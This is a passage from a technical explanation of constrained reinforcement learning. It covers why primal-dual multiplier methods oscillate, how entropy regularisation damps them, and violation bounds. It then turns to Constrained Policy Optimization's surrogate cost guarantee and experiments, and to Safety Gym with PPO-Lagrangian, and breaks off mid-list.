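OptPrimalDual-CMDP can keep breaking the limit forever, even if the agent already knows all rewards, costs and transition probabilities. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues trace the problem to the plain updates of the policy and the multiplier, which oscillate around the solution without converging. They add two terms that damp the oscillation. The resulting algorithm was the first efficient primal-dual method with a proven bound on positive-part violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

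### Why the plain algorithm circles the solution

The two-route robot shows the mechanism without any estimation errors. Let $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of driving through the hazard, and use one step size $\eta$ for both updates, as Müller and colleagues do. Exponential weights then become simple addition:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,(4 - 50\lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + 50\,\eta\,(p_k - \tfrac12)\bigr\}.$$

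The policy stops changing only when the multiplier is 0.08, and the multiplier stops changing only when $p$ is one half, but each variable reaches its value when the other is furthest from its own. Suppose the robot starts with $p = 1/2$ and a multiplier of zero. Hazard steps carry no penalty, so $p$ rises, the cost exceeds the limit of 25 and the multiplier starts to grow. By the time the multiplier reaches 0.08, $p$ has peaked at about 0.54, for a cost of 27. The cost is still over the limit, so the multiplier keeps growing and reaches about 0.16 when $p$ is back at one half. The higher penalty then pushes $p$ down to about 0.46, the multiplier drops back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

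For very small steps, one measure of distance from the solution stays constant along the whole path:

$$\Phi = -\tfrac12 \ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr) + \tfrac12\,(\lambda - 0.08)^2.$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the coin flip and the current policy, which is zero only when the two agree. When one term falls, the other rises by the same amount. With finite steps, however, $\Phi$ grows slightly at each update, and only the multiplier's floor at zero keeps the circle from widening.

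At a step size of 0.0005, a cycle takes about 500 episodes. Doubling the step size shortens it to about 250, but the cost still swings between roughly 23 and 27. Over 10,000 episodes at the smaller step size, the positive-part violation comes to about 6,400, while the signed violation stays close to zero.

The mixture policy of those 10,000 episodes has an expected cost of almost exactly 25. The last iterate's cost can be anywhere between 23 and 27, depending on when training stops. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the mixture is little help in practice, because deploying it requires storing every policy from training, and any single policy drawn from that store may be far over the limit. In practice, people deploy the last iterate.

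### Two terms that pull the iterates in

The remedy comes from Ding, Wei and colleagues, who proposed it for known CMDPs with a single constraint. It adds a small amount $\tau$ of regularisation to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi, \lambda) = L(\pi, \lambda) + \tau\Bigl(\text{Ent}(\pi) + \tfrac12 \lambda^2\Bigr), \qquad \text{Ent}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln \pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\Bigr].$$

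The entropy $\text{Ent}(\pi)$ is large when a policy spreads its probability over many actions. Since the policy player pushes $L_\tau$ up and the multiplier player pushes it down, the new terms favour random policies and small multipliers. The updates become

$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, \exp\Bigl(\eta\,\bigl[Q_{r,h} - \lambda_k Q_{c,h} + \tau\, Q_{\psi,h}\bigr](s,a)\Bigr),$$

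$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\Bigl\{\Lambda,\; \max\bigl\{0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\psi = -\ln \pi_k(a \mid s)$ is an extra reward for actions that the current policy rarely takes, and $Q_\psi$ is the expected sum of $\psi$ from that step on. The update in each episode first shrinks the multiplier by a fraction $\eta\tau$, then adjusts it for the cost.

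The entropy term has the same effect on the policy. For the robot, the extra reward for going through, compared with going around, is exactly $-x$, so the policy update turns into

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\tau)\,x_k + \eta\,(4 - 50\lambda_k).$$

Both variables now shrink slightly each episode, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. With $\tau = 0.5$ and the same step size of 0.0005, the swings halve in size about every 4,000 episodes. After 20,000 episodes, the cost stays within about 0.06 of its resting value.

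The cost settles slightly above the limit. At rest, the multiplier's shrinkage cancels the push from the constraint, so $\eta\tau\lambda = \eta\,(J_c - d)$ and the cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$, which is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for the robot. The entropy term does almost no harm here because the coin flip is already the most random policy. It reduces the reward somewhat when the best policy is nearly deterministic.

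A larger $\tau$ therefore damps the swings faster but moves the resting point further from the true solution. The step size also has to be small compared with $\tau$, or the outward drift caused by finite steps exceeds the damping. With $\tau = 0.5$, the robot's spiral turns outward again at step sizes above about 0.0016.

Without regularisation there may be no single point to converge to, as with the robot's tie between all values of $p$ at a multiplier of 0.08. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so each multiplier has one best policy, and the squared term singles out one multiplier. Müller and colleagues measure the distance to this pair with a general version of $\Phi$, which adds up the KL divergence over the states that the regularised solution visits. If the agent can evaluate its policies exactly, then up to logarithms

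$$\Phi_{k+1} \;\lesssim\; (1 - \eta\tau)^k\, \Phi_1 + \frac{\eta}{\tau}\, C,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the problem and the cap $\Lambda$. The first term is the inward pull, and the second is the price of finite steps. For $\tau = 0$ there is no pull at all.

They then translate closeness to the regularised solution into errors in the original problem:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \tau H \ln A,$$

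$$J_c(\pi_k) - d \;\le\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \tau\Lambda + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Bigl(\frac{H^2}{\xi} + \tau H \ln A\Bigr).$$

The division by $\Lambda$ is unusual. It lets the proof handle several constraints at once, but it also makes the guaranteed convergence slow. Reducing both errors to $\epsilon$ requires a cap of order $1/\epsilon$, which in turn requires $\tau$ of order $\epsilon^2$ and a step size of order $\epsilon^6$. The number of updates then grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$.

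### The K^0.93 bound

In an unknown CMDP, the agent replaces exact values with optimistic estimates, much as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The only addition is a bonus on the entropy term, which is needed because the agent doesn't know how often it will reach the states where it acts randomly. Each episode takes about as much computation as in the plain algorithm.

For a run of $K$ episodes, Müller and colleagues set $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, a step size proportional to $K^{-5/7}$ and a cap proportional to $K^{1/14}$. With high probability, the positive-part violation and the positive-part loss of reward are then each at most a constant times $K^{13/14}$ (about $K^{0.93}$). The step size and cap both depend on the Slater gap, so the designer needs an idea of its size, although Müller and colleagues describe the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

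Like any bound on positive-part violation, this one limits the share of unsafe episodes. At most about $K^{-1/14}/\epsilon$ of the episodes can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. This share tends to zero slowly, since halving it takes 16,384 times as many episodes. If the constant were 1, the bound would allow up to 52% of episodes to exceed the limit by 1 or more after 10,000 episodes, and up to 37% after a million. A $\sqrt{K}$ bound with the same constant would allow 1% and 0.1%.

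The real constant is much larger than 1. For a problem with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint, the factors in the proof add up to at least 145, even with the largest possible Slater gap and without hidden constants or logarithms. No run can have a violation above $HK$, and the bound falls below this trivial limit only after more than $10^{20}$ episodes. The bound is useful because it shows that a primal-dual algorithm can stop violating the constraint.

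By training against a slightly stricter limit, the designer can keep most episodes within the original limit instead of almost within it. With the $K^{13/14}$ bound, the margin between the two limits shrinks as $K^{-1/28}$, which is still 0.61 for a million episodes if the constant is 1.

### The simulation with five states

Müller and colleagues also tested whether the oscillation appears when an agent learns. They generated a random CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and drew a reward for each entry uniformly at random. For the constraint they used a second reward, equal to one minus the first plus a little noise, whose total had to stay above a threshold. This put reward and constraint in direct conflict. When the two are drawn independently, they rarely conflict much, so the agent can satisfy the constraint easily and nothing oscillates.

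Each algorithm ran five times for 4,000 episodes each. The plain algorithm used six step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2. The regularised one used three step sizes, each with two values of $\tau$, 0.01 and 0.02. The published curves show each algorithm's best configuration of the six, chosen after the runs by positive-part regret and violation.

The plain algorithm kept swinging across the limit until the end of the run, while the regularised algorithm's swings died down. The plain algorithm scored better on the signed measures. Its signed reward loss could even be negative, because by being unsafe it earned more reward on average than the best safe policy. On the positive-part measures, the regularised algorithm scored better. Müller and colleagues argue from the persistent swings that the plain algorithm's total must keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, although it may appear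 to level off within 4,000 episodes.

A larger learning rate made the plain algorithm oscillate faster without shrinking the swings, as in the robot example. Only the amount of regularisation changed their size. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared plain and regularised versions of the dual algorithm, which computes the best policy for each multiplier value.

None of these runs used the parameters from the theorem, which were too conservative to show a benefit in a reasonable number of episodes. For 4,000 episodes, the theorem gives a $\tau$ of about 0.31, at least 15 times the tuned values, and a step size of at most 0.0005, about a hundredth of the smallest tuned step size. With these settings, the factor $(1-\eta\tau)^k$ would only halve the initial distance $\Phi_1$ over the whole run, and the regularised solution would be far from the true one. The tuned exploration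 bonus was also small, at $0.08/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits.

So the simulation supports the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem. It also uses only one small environment with one constraint, although Müller and colleagues report seeing the oscillations with other random seeds and problem sizes.

### Reaching √K without offsetting

The earlier algorithm by Müller, Ramponi and colleagues already had a $\sqrt{K}$ bound on positive-part violation, at the price of a known safe policy and a long pre-training phase. It avoids the circling by a different route, the augmented Lagrangian. In each episode the agent looks for the policy that maximises

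$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr\}^2,$$

with optimistic estimates in place of the true values. Because the penalty is quadratic, it gets steeper as the cost rises. The two-route robot with a multiplier of zero and $\eta = 0.01$ would go through with probability 0.66, at a cost of 33. The multiplier update then gives 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, and from the second episode on, the unique best choice is the coin flip.

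Ordinary planning methods can't maximise this objective directly because a squared expectation isn't a sum of rewards per step. To approximate the solution, the agent has to solve a sequence of ordinary planning problems in every episode, which Müller and colleagues (2024) consider too inefficient.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved the bound on both positive-part measures from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt{K}$ later the same year. Their algorithm improves the policy state by state, without a linear program. It sets the multiplier to $(H+1)/\xi$ if the optimistic cost estimate of the current policy is above the limit, and to zero otherwise, instead of searching for the right value.

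With a high value of 0.16, the robot's objective is $6 + 4p$ for $p$ up to one half and $10 - 4p$ beyond it, so it has a single peak at the coin flip, $p = 1/2$. A fixed penalty can't produce this peak because it also penalizes hazard steps that are within the limit. The switch also removes the obstacle in the proof for OptPrimalDual-CMDP, where the comparison multiplier had to stay the same in safe and unsafe episodes. However, it makes the policy update harder, since the objective can now change abruptly from one episode to the next. Stradi and colleagues therefore use a policy-learning algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily. The designer has to supply the Slater gap $\xi$.

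The same group also relaxes the assumption of a fixed environment. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of order $\sqrt{K} + C$ on regret and positive-part violation, where $C$ measures how much rewards and costs drift over the run.

The best possible growth rate for regret is $\sqrt{K}$, but violation can grow more slowly. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularisation with a safety margin that shrinks over time and claims a positive-part violation that hardly grows with the number of episodes.

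### Guarantees for the last iterate

A $\sqrt{K}$ bound on positive-part violation still allows a bad policy in any particular episode, including the last. A designer who trains once and deploys the final policy needs a guarantee for that policy. The regularised algorithm of Müller and colleagues provides such a guarantee, but in an unknown CMDP the number of episodes required grows as $\epsilon^{-14}$.

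Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, reduce this to $\epsilon^{-6}$, mainly through a better choice of cap. They fix $\Lambda$ at $2H\ln(eA)/\xi$, which is always above the regularised multiplier. The cap therefore doesn't affect the regularised solution, where the excess is at most $\tau$ times the multiplier, as in the robot example. This removes the term with $1/\Lambda$, so the cap doesn't have to grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and $\tau$ can be of order $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$.

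Lu and colleagues study the optimisation problem separately from exploration. They start from a method that solves the entropy-regularised problem accurately for each value of the multiplier, which takes many policy updates per multiplier step. They show that one policy update per step is enough if the agent first solves the problem accurately for the initial multiplier. The number of policy-gradient evaluations then grows as $\epsilon^{-3.5}$. With two updates per step the rate improves to $\epsilon^{-2.75}$, and with more it approaches $\epsilon^{-2}$.

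| Algorithm | Setting | What the rate counts | Growth | Factor for halving the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Exact policy values | Updates | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 |
| Lu and colleagues | No exploration | Policy-gradient evaluations | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 |
| Müller and colleagues | Unknown CMDP | Episodes | $\epsilon^{-14}$ | 16,384 |
| Tran and colleagues | Unknown CMDP | Episodes | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 |

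The rates for known problems count policy-gradient evaluations, while those for unknown problems count episodes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even the faster rate for unknown CMDPs is well short of the known lower bound of $\epsilon^{-2}$, under which halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by 4.

Tran and colleagues repeated the comparison of plain and regularised updates on a small synthetic problem, with 15,000 policy updates and 30 random seeds. They measured oscillation within each run because averaging runs that are out of step can hide it. Regularisation again reduced the oscillation substantially. PID control, which engineers use to steady thermostats and motors, also damps the multiplier's oscillation in neural agents, but it has no comparable convergence proof.

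## Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017

Even a damped multiplier needs many episodes to reach the right value, and the agent may exceed the limit in the meantime. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm for neural networks that predates the tabular bounds, is designed to avoid this delay. At each update, it looks for the best new policy whose expected cost is predicted to be within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained problems that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the limit at every iteration.

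### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

After running its current policy $\pi_k$, the agent has a batch of data and wants to know what a different policy $\pi$ would cost. CPO's theory uses discounted totals, in which a cost incurred $t$ steps into the episode counts $\gamma^t$ times its size. For such totals, a known identity gives the exact change in cost:

$$J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr].$$

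Here $A_c$ is the cost advantage under $\pi_k$. The distribution $\rho_\pi$ gives the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in each state.

The agent can't evaluate the right-hand side, because it has not yet run $\pi$ and doesn't know which states it would visit. CPO therefore uses the states that $\pi_k$ visited. This gives the surrogate cost

$$\hat J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr],$$

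which the agent can estimate from the data it already has.

The surrogate can underestimate a new policy's cost because it uses the current policy's state visits. Suppose a robot reaches a hazard only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and the hazard then costs 50 in total. Discounting over two steps is small enough to ignore. The current policy turns left with probability 0.1 at each junction, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. A candidate policy turns left with probability 0.5 at each, so its expected cost is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. The surrogate estimate is only 4.5, because the current policy reaches the second junction in a tenth of episodes, while the candidate would reach it in half. With a cost limit of 5, the candidate satisfies the surrogate constraint but exceeds the actual limit by 7.5.

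### The bound

Achiam and colleagues proved how large this error can be. It comes entirely from the difference between the two state distributions, so it is at most the total difference between them, times the largest average cost advantage in any state, divided by $1-\gamma$. Write

$$\epsilon = \max_s \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A_c(s,a)]\,\bigr|$$

for that largest average. It is zero when the two policies are the same, because the advantages of $\pi_k$ average to zero over its own actions.

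The state distributions differ only because the policies choose different actions. Let $D_{TV}(s)$ be the total variation distance in state $s$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Once the policies have chosen different actions, the agent may be in different states for the rest of the episode, whose effective length is $1/(1-\gamma)$. This leads to

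$$\sum_s \bigl|\rho_\pi(s) - \rho_{\pi_k}(s)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k}}\bigl[D_{TV}(s)\bigr].$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts the distance into a KL divergence. If the average KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\delta$, the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Combining the steps gives

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J_c(\pi) + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

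Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any single state. CPO's bound uses the average divergence, which is smaller and which existing algorithms limit in practice. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), which builds on CPO, interprets the result as a bound on the error from replacing a difference in returns with an average advantage.

### The trust region

CPO's ideal update solves the problem

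$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where $A_r$ is the reward advantage and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The policies that satisfy the last condition form the trust region. Since the surrogate cost of the new policy is at most $d$, the bound becomes a guarantee:

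$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The designer chooses the cost limit $d$, the trust region size $\delta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, while $\epsilon$ depends on the environment and the new policy. The same argument, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages, bounds how much reward the agent can lose in one update.

A stricter version of the update would keep the policy within the cost limit if it started there. It adds the possible error to the surrogate and requires $\hat J_c(\pi) + \beta \sqrt{\bar D_{KL}} \le d$ with $\beta = \sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Achiam and colleagues rejected it because the steps would be too small. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta$ is about 1,400. A policy that is 5 below the limit could then move by a divergence of at most $(5/1400)^2$, or 0.000013, even if the surrogate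 cost stayed the same. That is nearly 800 times smaller than a typical trust region with $\delta = 0.01$. CPO omits this error term to take larger steps, so its updates may violate the limit.

### When the guarantee is informative

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible violation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon \;\approx\; 1{,}400\,\epsilon.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the guarantee is informative only if $d + 1400\,\epsilon$ is below 100. Even with a cost limit of zero, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.071, and with a limit of 25, below about 0.054. To guarantee that the cost exceeds the limit by no more than 1, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0007.

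These values are tiny for a quantity that can reach 100. The two-route robot has cost advantages of +25 and −25, so raising the probability of going through from 0.50 to 0.51 gives an average cost advantage of 0.5 at the fork. The true cost rises by 0.5, but the guarantee allows a violation of 700, seven times the maximum possible cost.

The bound is this loose because it treats every state as if it were the worst one and assumes that every change of action leads to the worst possible outcome. But the trust region alone doesn't rule out serious errors. In the example with two junctions, the two policies diverge by about 0.5 at each junction. A state that the robot passes through once per episode has a weight of at most 1% in the average, so the average divergence is only about 0.006. The update that raises the cost from 0.5 to 12.5 therefore satisfies both of CPO's conditions with $\delta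 = 0.01$ and a cost limit of 5.

The guarantee also weakens as the agent plans further ahead. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the value in the CPO experiments, the allowance is about 5,600 $\epsilon$ and the maximum total cost is 200. To bring the allowance back to 1,400 $\epsilon$, the designer would have to make $\delta$ about 16 times smaller. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a different kind of constraint, and its bound has the same factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$. It also notes that its bound, like the original, leaves out any error in estimating the advantages and the expected costs.

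### The update in practice

A network with thousands of weights makes the ideal update too expensive to solve directly, so CPO solves a simpler problem. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, $g$ the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ the gradient of the surrogate cost and $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess over the limit. For small steps, reward and cost change almost linearly, and the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

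$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The matrix $H$, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the action probabilities. The solution has the form

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\mu}\, H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

The multiplier $\mu$ belongs to the trust region, and $\lambda$ is the familiar price on cost. With a single cost constraint, both have closed formulas. Let $q = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $s = b^\top H^{-1} b$. When both constraints hold with equality,

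$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \mu c}{s}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint is higher if the direction that increases reward also increases cost (a large $r$), or if the policy is already over the cost limit (a positive $c$). Unlike a primal-dual method, CPO computes this multiplier from scratch at every update, so its value can jump from zero to high in one step.

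The policy network for the humanoid robot in the experiments has about 9,000 weights, so $H$ has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update is impractical. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by multiplying $H$ by a series of vectors.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region is predicted to bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the recovery step

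$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\; H^{-1} b,$$

which lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region permits. The following table shows the different cases for an invented network with two weights, where $g = (1, 1)$, $b = (0, 10)$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $H$ is the identity matrix. Only the second weight affects cost.

| Current excess $c$ | Price $\lambda$ | Step $x$ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess afterwards |
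|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | (0.14, 0.14) | +0.28 | −1.59 |
| 0 | 0.10 | (0.20, 0) | +0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | (0.17, −0.10) | +0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | none (recovery) | (0, −0.20) | −0.20 | 1 |

When its cost is well below the limit, the agent follows the reward gradient. At the limit, it changes only the weight that doesn't affect cost. When its cost is 1 over the limit, it gives up most of the possible reward gain to return to the limit in one update. When its cost is 3 over, one update isn't enough, because no step in the trust region lowers the predicted cost by more than 2.

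The linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, so the proposed step may still violate the constraints of the ideal update. CPO checks for this with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the estimated surrogate cost and KL divergence are within their limits.

Later methods try to avoid infeasible updates. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) improves reward and projects the policy onto the constraint set, which keeps every update feasible. The method in *Embedding Safety into RL* uses a smaller trust region inside CPO's, and its update approaches CPO's as a parameter goes to zero.

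### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The cost bound holds for any policy that satisfies the two constraints of the ideal update, even if it doesn't maximise reward. Linearising the problem, though the most visible approximation, is therefore not what breaks the guarantee, because a line search with exact values would restore both constraints.

The guarantee fails at the line search because CPO checks estimates from a batch of data. The current policy's true cost is unknown, and the cost advantages come from a learned critic. The batch was collected with the current policy, so the check doesn't measure whether the new policy visits more dangerous states. After a recovery step, the theorem doesn't apply even with exact values, since the new policy's surrogate cost may still exceed the limit.

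In experiments with the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that they had to rely more on the critic's short-range predictions when estimating cost advantages. Otherwise, CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. When this gradient is overestimated, a small correction lowers the cost by less than predicted.

Achiam and colleagues built in a margin by making the cost more pessimistic, a technique they call cost shaping. A small network predicted the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and they added this probability to the cost. The agent therefore also incurs cost before it reaches a hazard, when it can still turn away.

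### The 2017 experiments

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running fast along a wide circle, but each step outside a narrow strip incurs a cost of 1. The four-legged "ant", for example, runs along a circle with a radius of 10 and has to stay within 3 of the strip's centre line. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

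| Environment | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

All runs used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The main baseline was a primal-dual method with the same trust region, line search and cost shaping as CPO. It differed only in using the usual gradual update for its multiplier. The second baseline was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence as CPO does but ignores cost. TRPO exceeded the cost limit in every environment, which confirms that reward and cost conflict in these tasks.

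Achiam and colleagues reported learning curves but no table of final scores. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the simple point robot. The primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected earlier in training. Its reward was no better than CPO's overall.

The clearest failure was in Ant-Circle. For about 350 updates, the ant had not yet learned to run and stayed roughly within the limit. Once it learned to run, it left the strip and its cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough to prevent it.

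The learning rate accounts for much of this delay. At the reported rate of 0.01, a cost 10 above the limit raises the multiplier by 0.1 per update. In a separate test on the same task, a fixed penalty of 1 was too low to prevent massive costs, and a penalty of 5 kept the ant from learning to earn any reward, so a suitable multiplier seems to lie between 1 and 5. If the cost stays 10 above the limit, the baseline's multiplier takes 10 updates to rise from zero to 1 and 50 to reach 5. Each update uses at least 200 episodes, so the agent spends at least 2,000 episodes over the limit before the multiplier reaches 1.

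Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and the higher one did better. They didn't test whether an even higher rate would have prevented the spike. Their case for CPO is partly that the designer doesn't have to find this rate. In the point environments, they also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward.

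Except in Point-Gather, the published cost curves include the added failure probability, because CPO constrained that combined quantity rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison of true cost on the two ant tasks, CPO nearly met the limit without cost shaping, and shaping removed most of the remaining violation.

When costs are rare, even estimates of the current policy's average cost are noisy. In Ant-Gather, the limit is one bomb in five episodes, and a batch may contain only about 200 episodes. If bomb contacts are rare and independent, the standard error of the average cost is about 0.03, or 16% of the limit. In Point-Gather, where a batch has more than 3,000 episodes, the standard error is about 5% of the limit. This may be one reason CPO tracked the limit more closely there.

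### Achiam's later assessment

In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reprints the 2017 experiments but adds that CPO's advantage over primal-dual methods is "complicated and merits further analysis". By then, he had tested CPO on Safety Gym, where it violated the constraint in nearly every environment while multiplier-based methods mostly satisfied it. He writes that this contradicts the 2017 result.

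Achiam attributes the failure to errors in the surrogate. The surrogate cost appeared to be within the limit, as intended, but the true cost exceeded it. He also concludes that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those in the original paper. For example, their layouts change every episode, whereas the Circle task has a fixed strip.

The two update rules suggest why a surrogate error hurts CPO more. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the surrogate underestimates the cost of every new policy by 5. CPO measures a cost of 30, computes an update that should bring it to 25, and ends up at 30 again. It recomputes its multiplier from scratch at each update, so it never corrects for the repeated error. An adaptive multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25, so the penalty on cost grows until the excess disappears. This multiplier carries over from one update to the next, which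 made it slow in Ant-Circle but also makes it robust to a persistent error.

The Safety Gym version of CPO omitted the 2017 method's failure predictor, and losing the margin it provided may have contributed to the violations. But in 2017 CPO had stayed near the limit on both ant tasks without the predictor, so its absence alone probably doesn't explain why CPO failed in almost every environment.

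Achiam still considers slow adaptation the main weakness of a standard multiplier, and he didn't return to the older view that it is good enough. He set out to combine CPO's quick reactions with the reliability of multiplier methods across tasks.

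## PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym, 2019

The evidence that multiplier methods are more reliable than CPO comes from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in November 2019. Until then, papers on safe exploration had used different tasks and different measures of harm, which made their algorithms hard to compare. Reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded in simulators, where a crash does no damage. Ray and colleagues expected safe exploration to become more pressing as agents that deal with people or very complex systems increasingly had to learn in the real world.

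### Three robots on a cluttered floor

Every Safety Gym environment places one robot on a simulated floor. Point has one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do a task.

Each robot attempts three tasks at two levels of difficulty, which gives 18 constrained environments. Another nine environments have no unsafe objects, so researchers can use them to check whether an agent can learn the task at all.

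| Task | The robot earns reward for | Unsafe at level 1 | Unsafe at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Driving or walking to a series of goal areas | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is highlighted | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Pushing a box into a series of goal areas | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

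Vases are small, fragile blocks, pillars are fixed barriers, and gremlins are objects that move quickly. The robot senses them with a simulated lidar, which has a separate reading for each kind of object. It earns a reward for completing a task and a bonus for every movement in the right direction, so it gets useful feedback long before it reaches its first goal.

The cost of a step is 1 if the robot makes any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. A robot that pushes against a vase for three steps incurs a cost of 3, and touching two vases at once incurs the same cost as touching one. All kinds of unsafe contact count towards the same limit. Since every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the limit of 25 allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues chose this limit for their experiments, but the benchmark doesn't prescribe one.

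The simulator rearranges all objects at random before each episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path. This also makes the cost noisier, because under the same policy one layout may have a clear route to the goal and the next may have a hazard in the way.

Achiam later cautioned that Safety Gym tests whether a learning procedure works, not whether a real system is safe to deploy. He called its hazards crude versions of those real robots face.

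### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

OpenAI's blog post *Safety Gym* (2019), published with the release, illustrates the method with a self-driving car that receives a penalty for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues describe their version only briefly, as gradient ascent on the policy and gradient descent on the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a later code library, sets out the individual steps. One iteration goes as follows:

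1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost.
2. It averages the total cost of these episodes to estimate $J_c$ and makes the usual multiplier update with this estimate.
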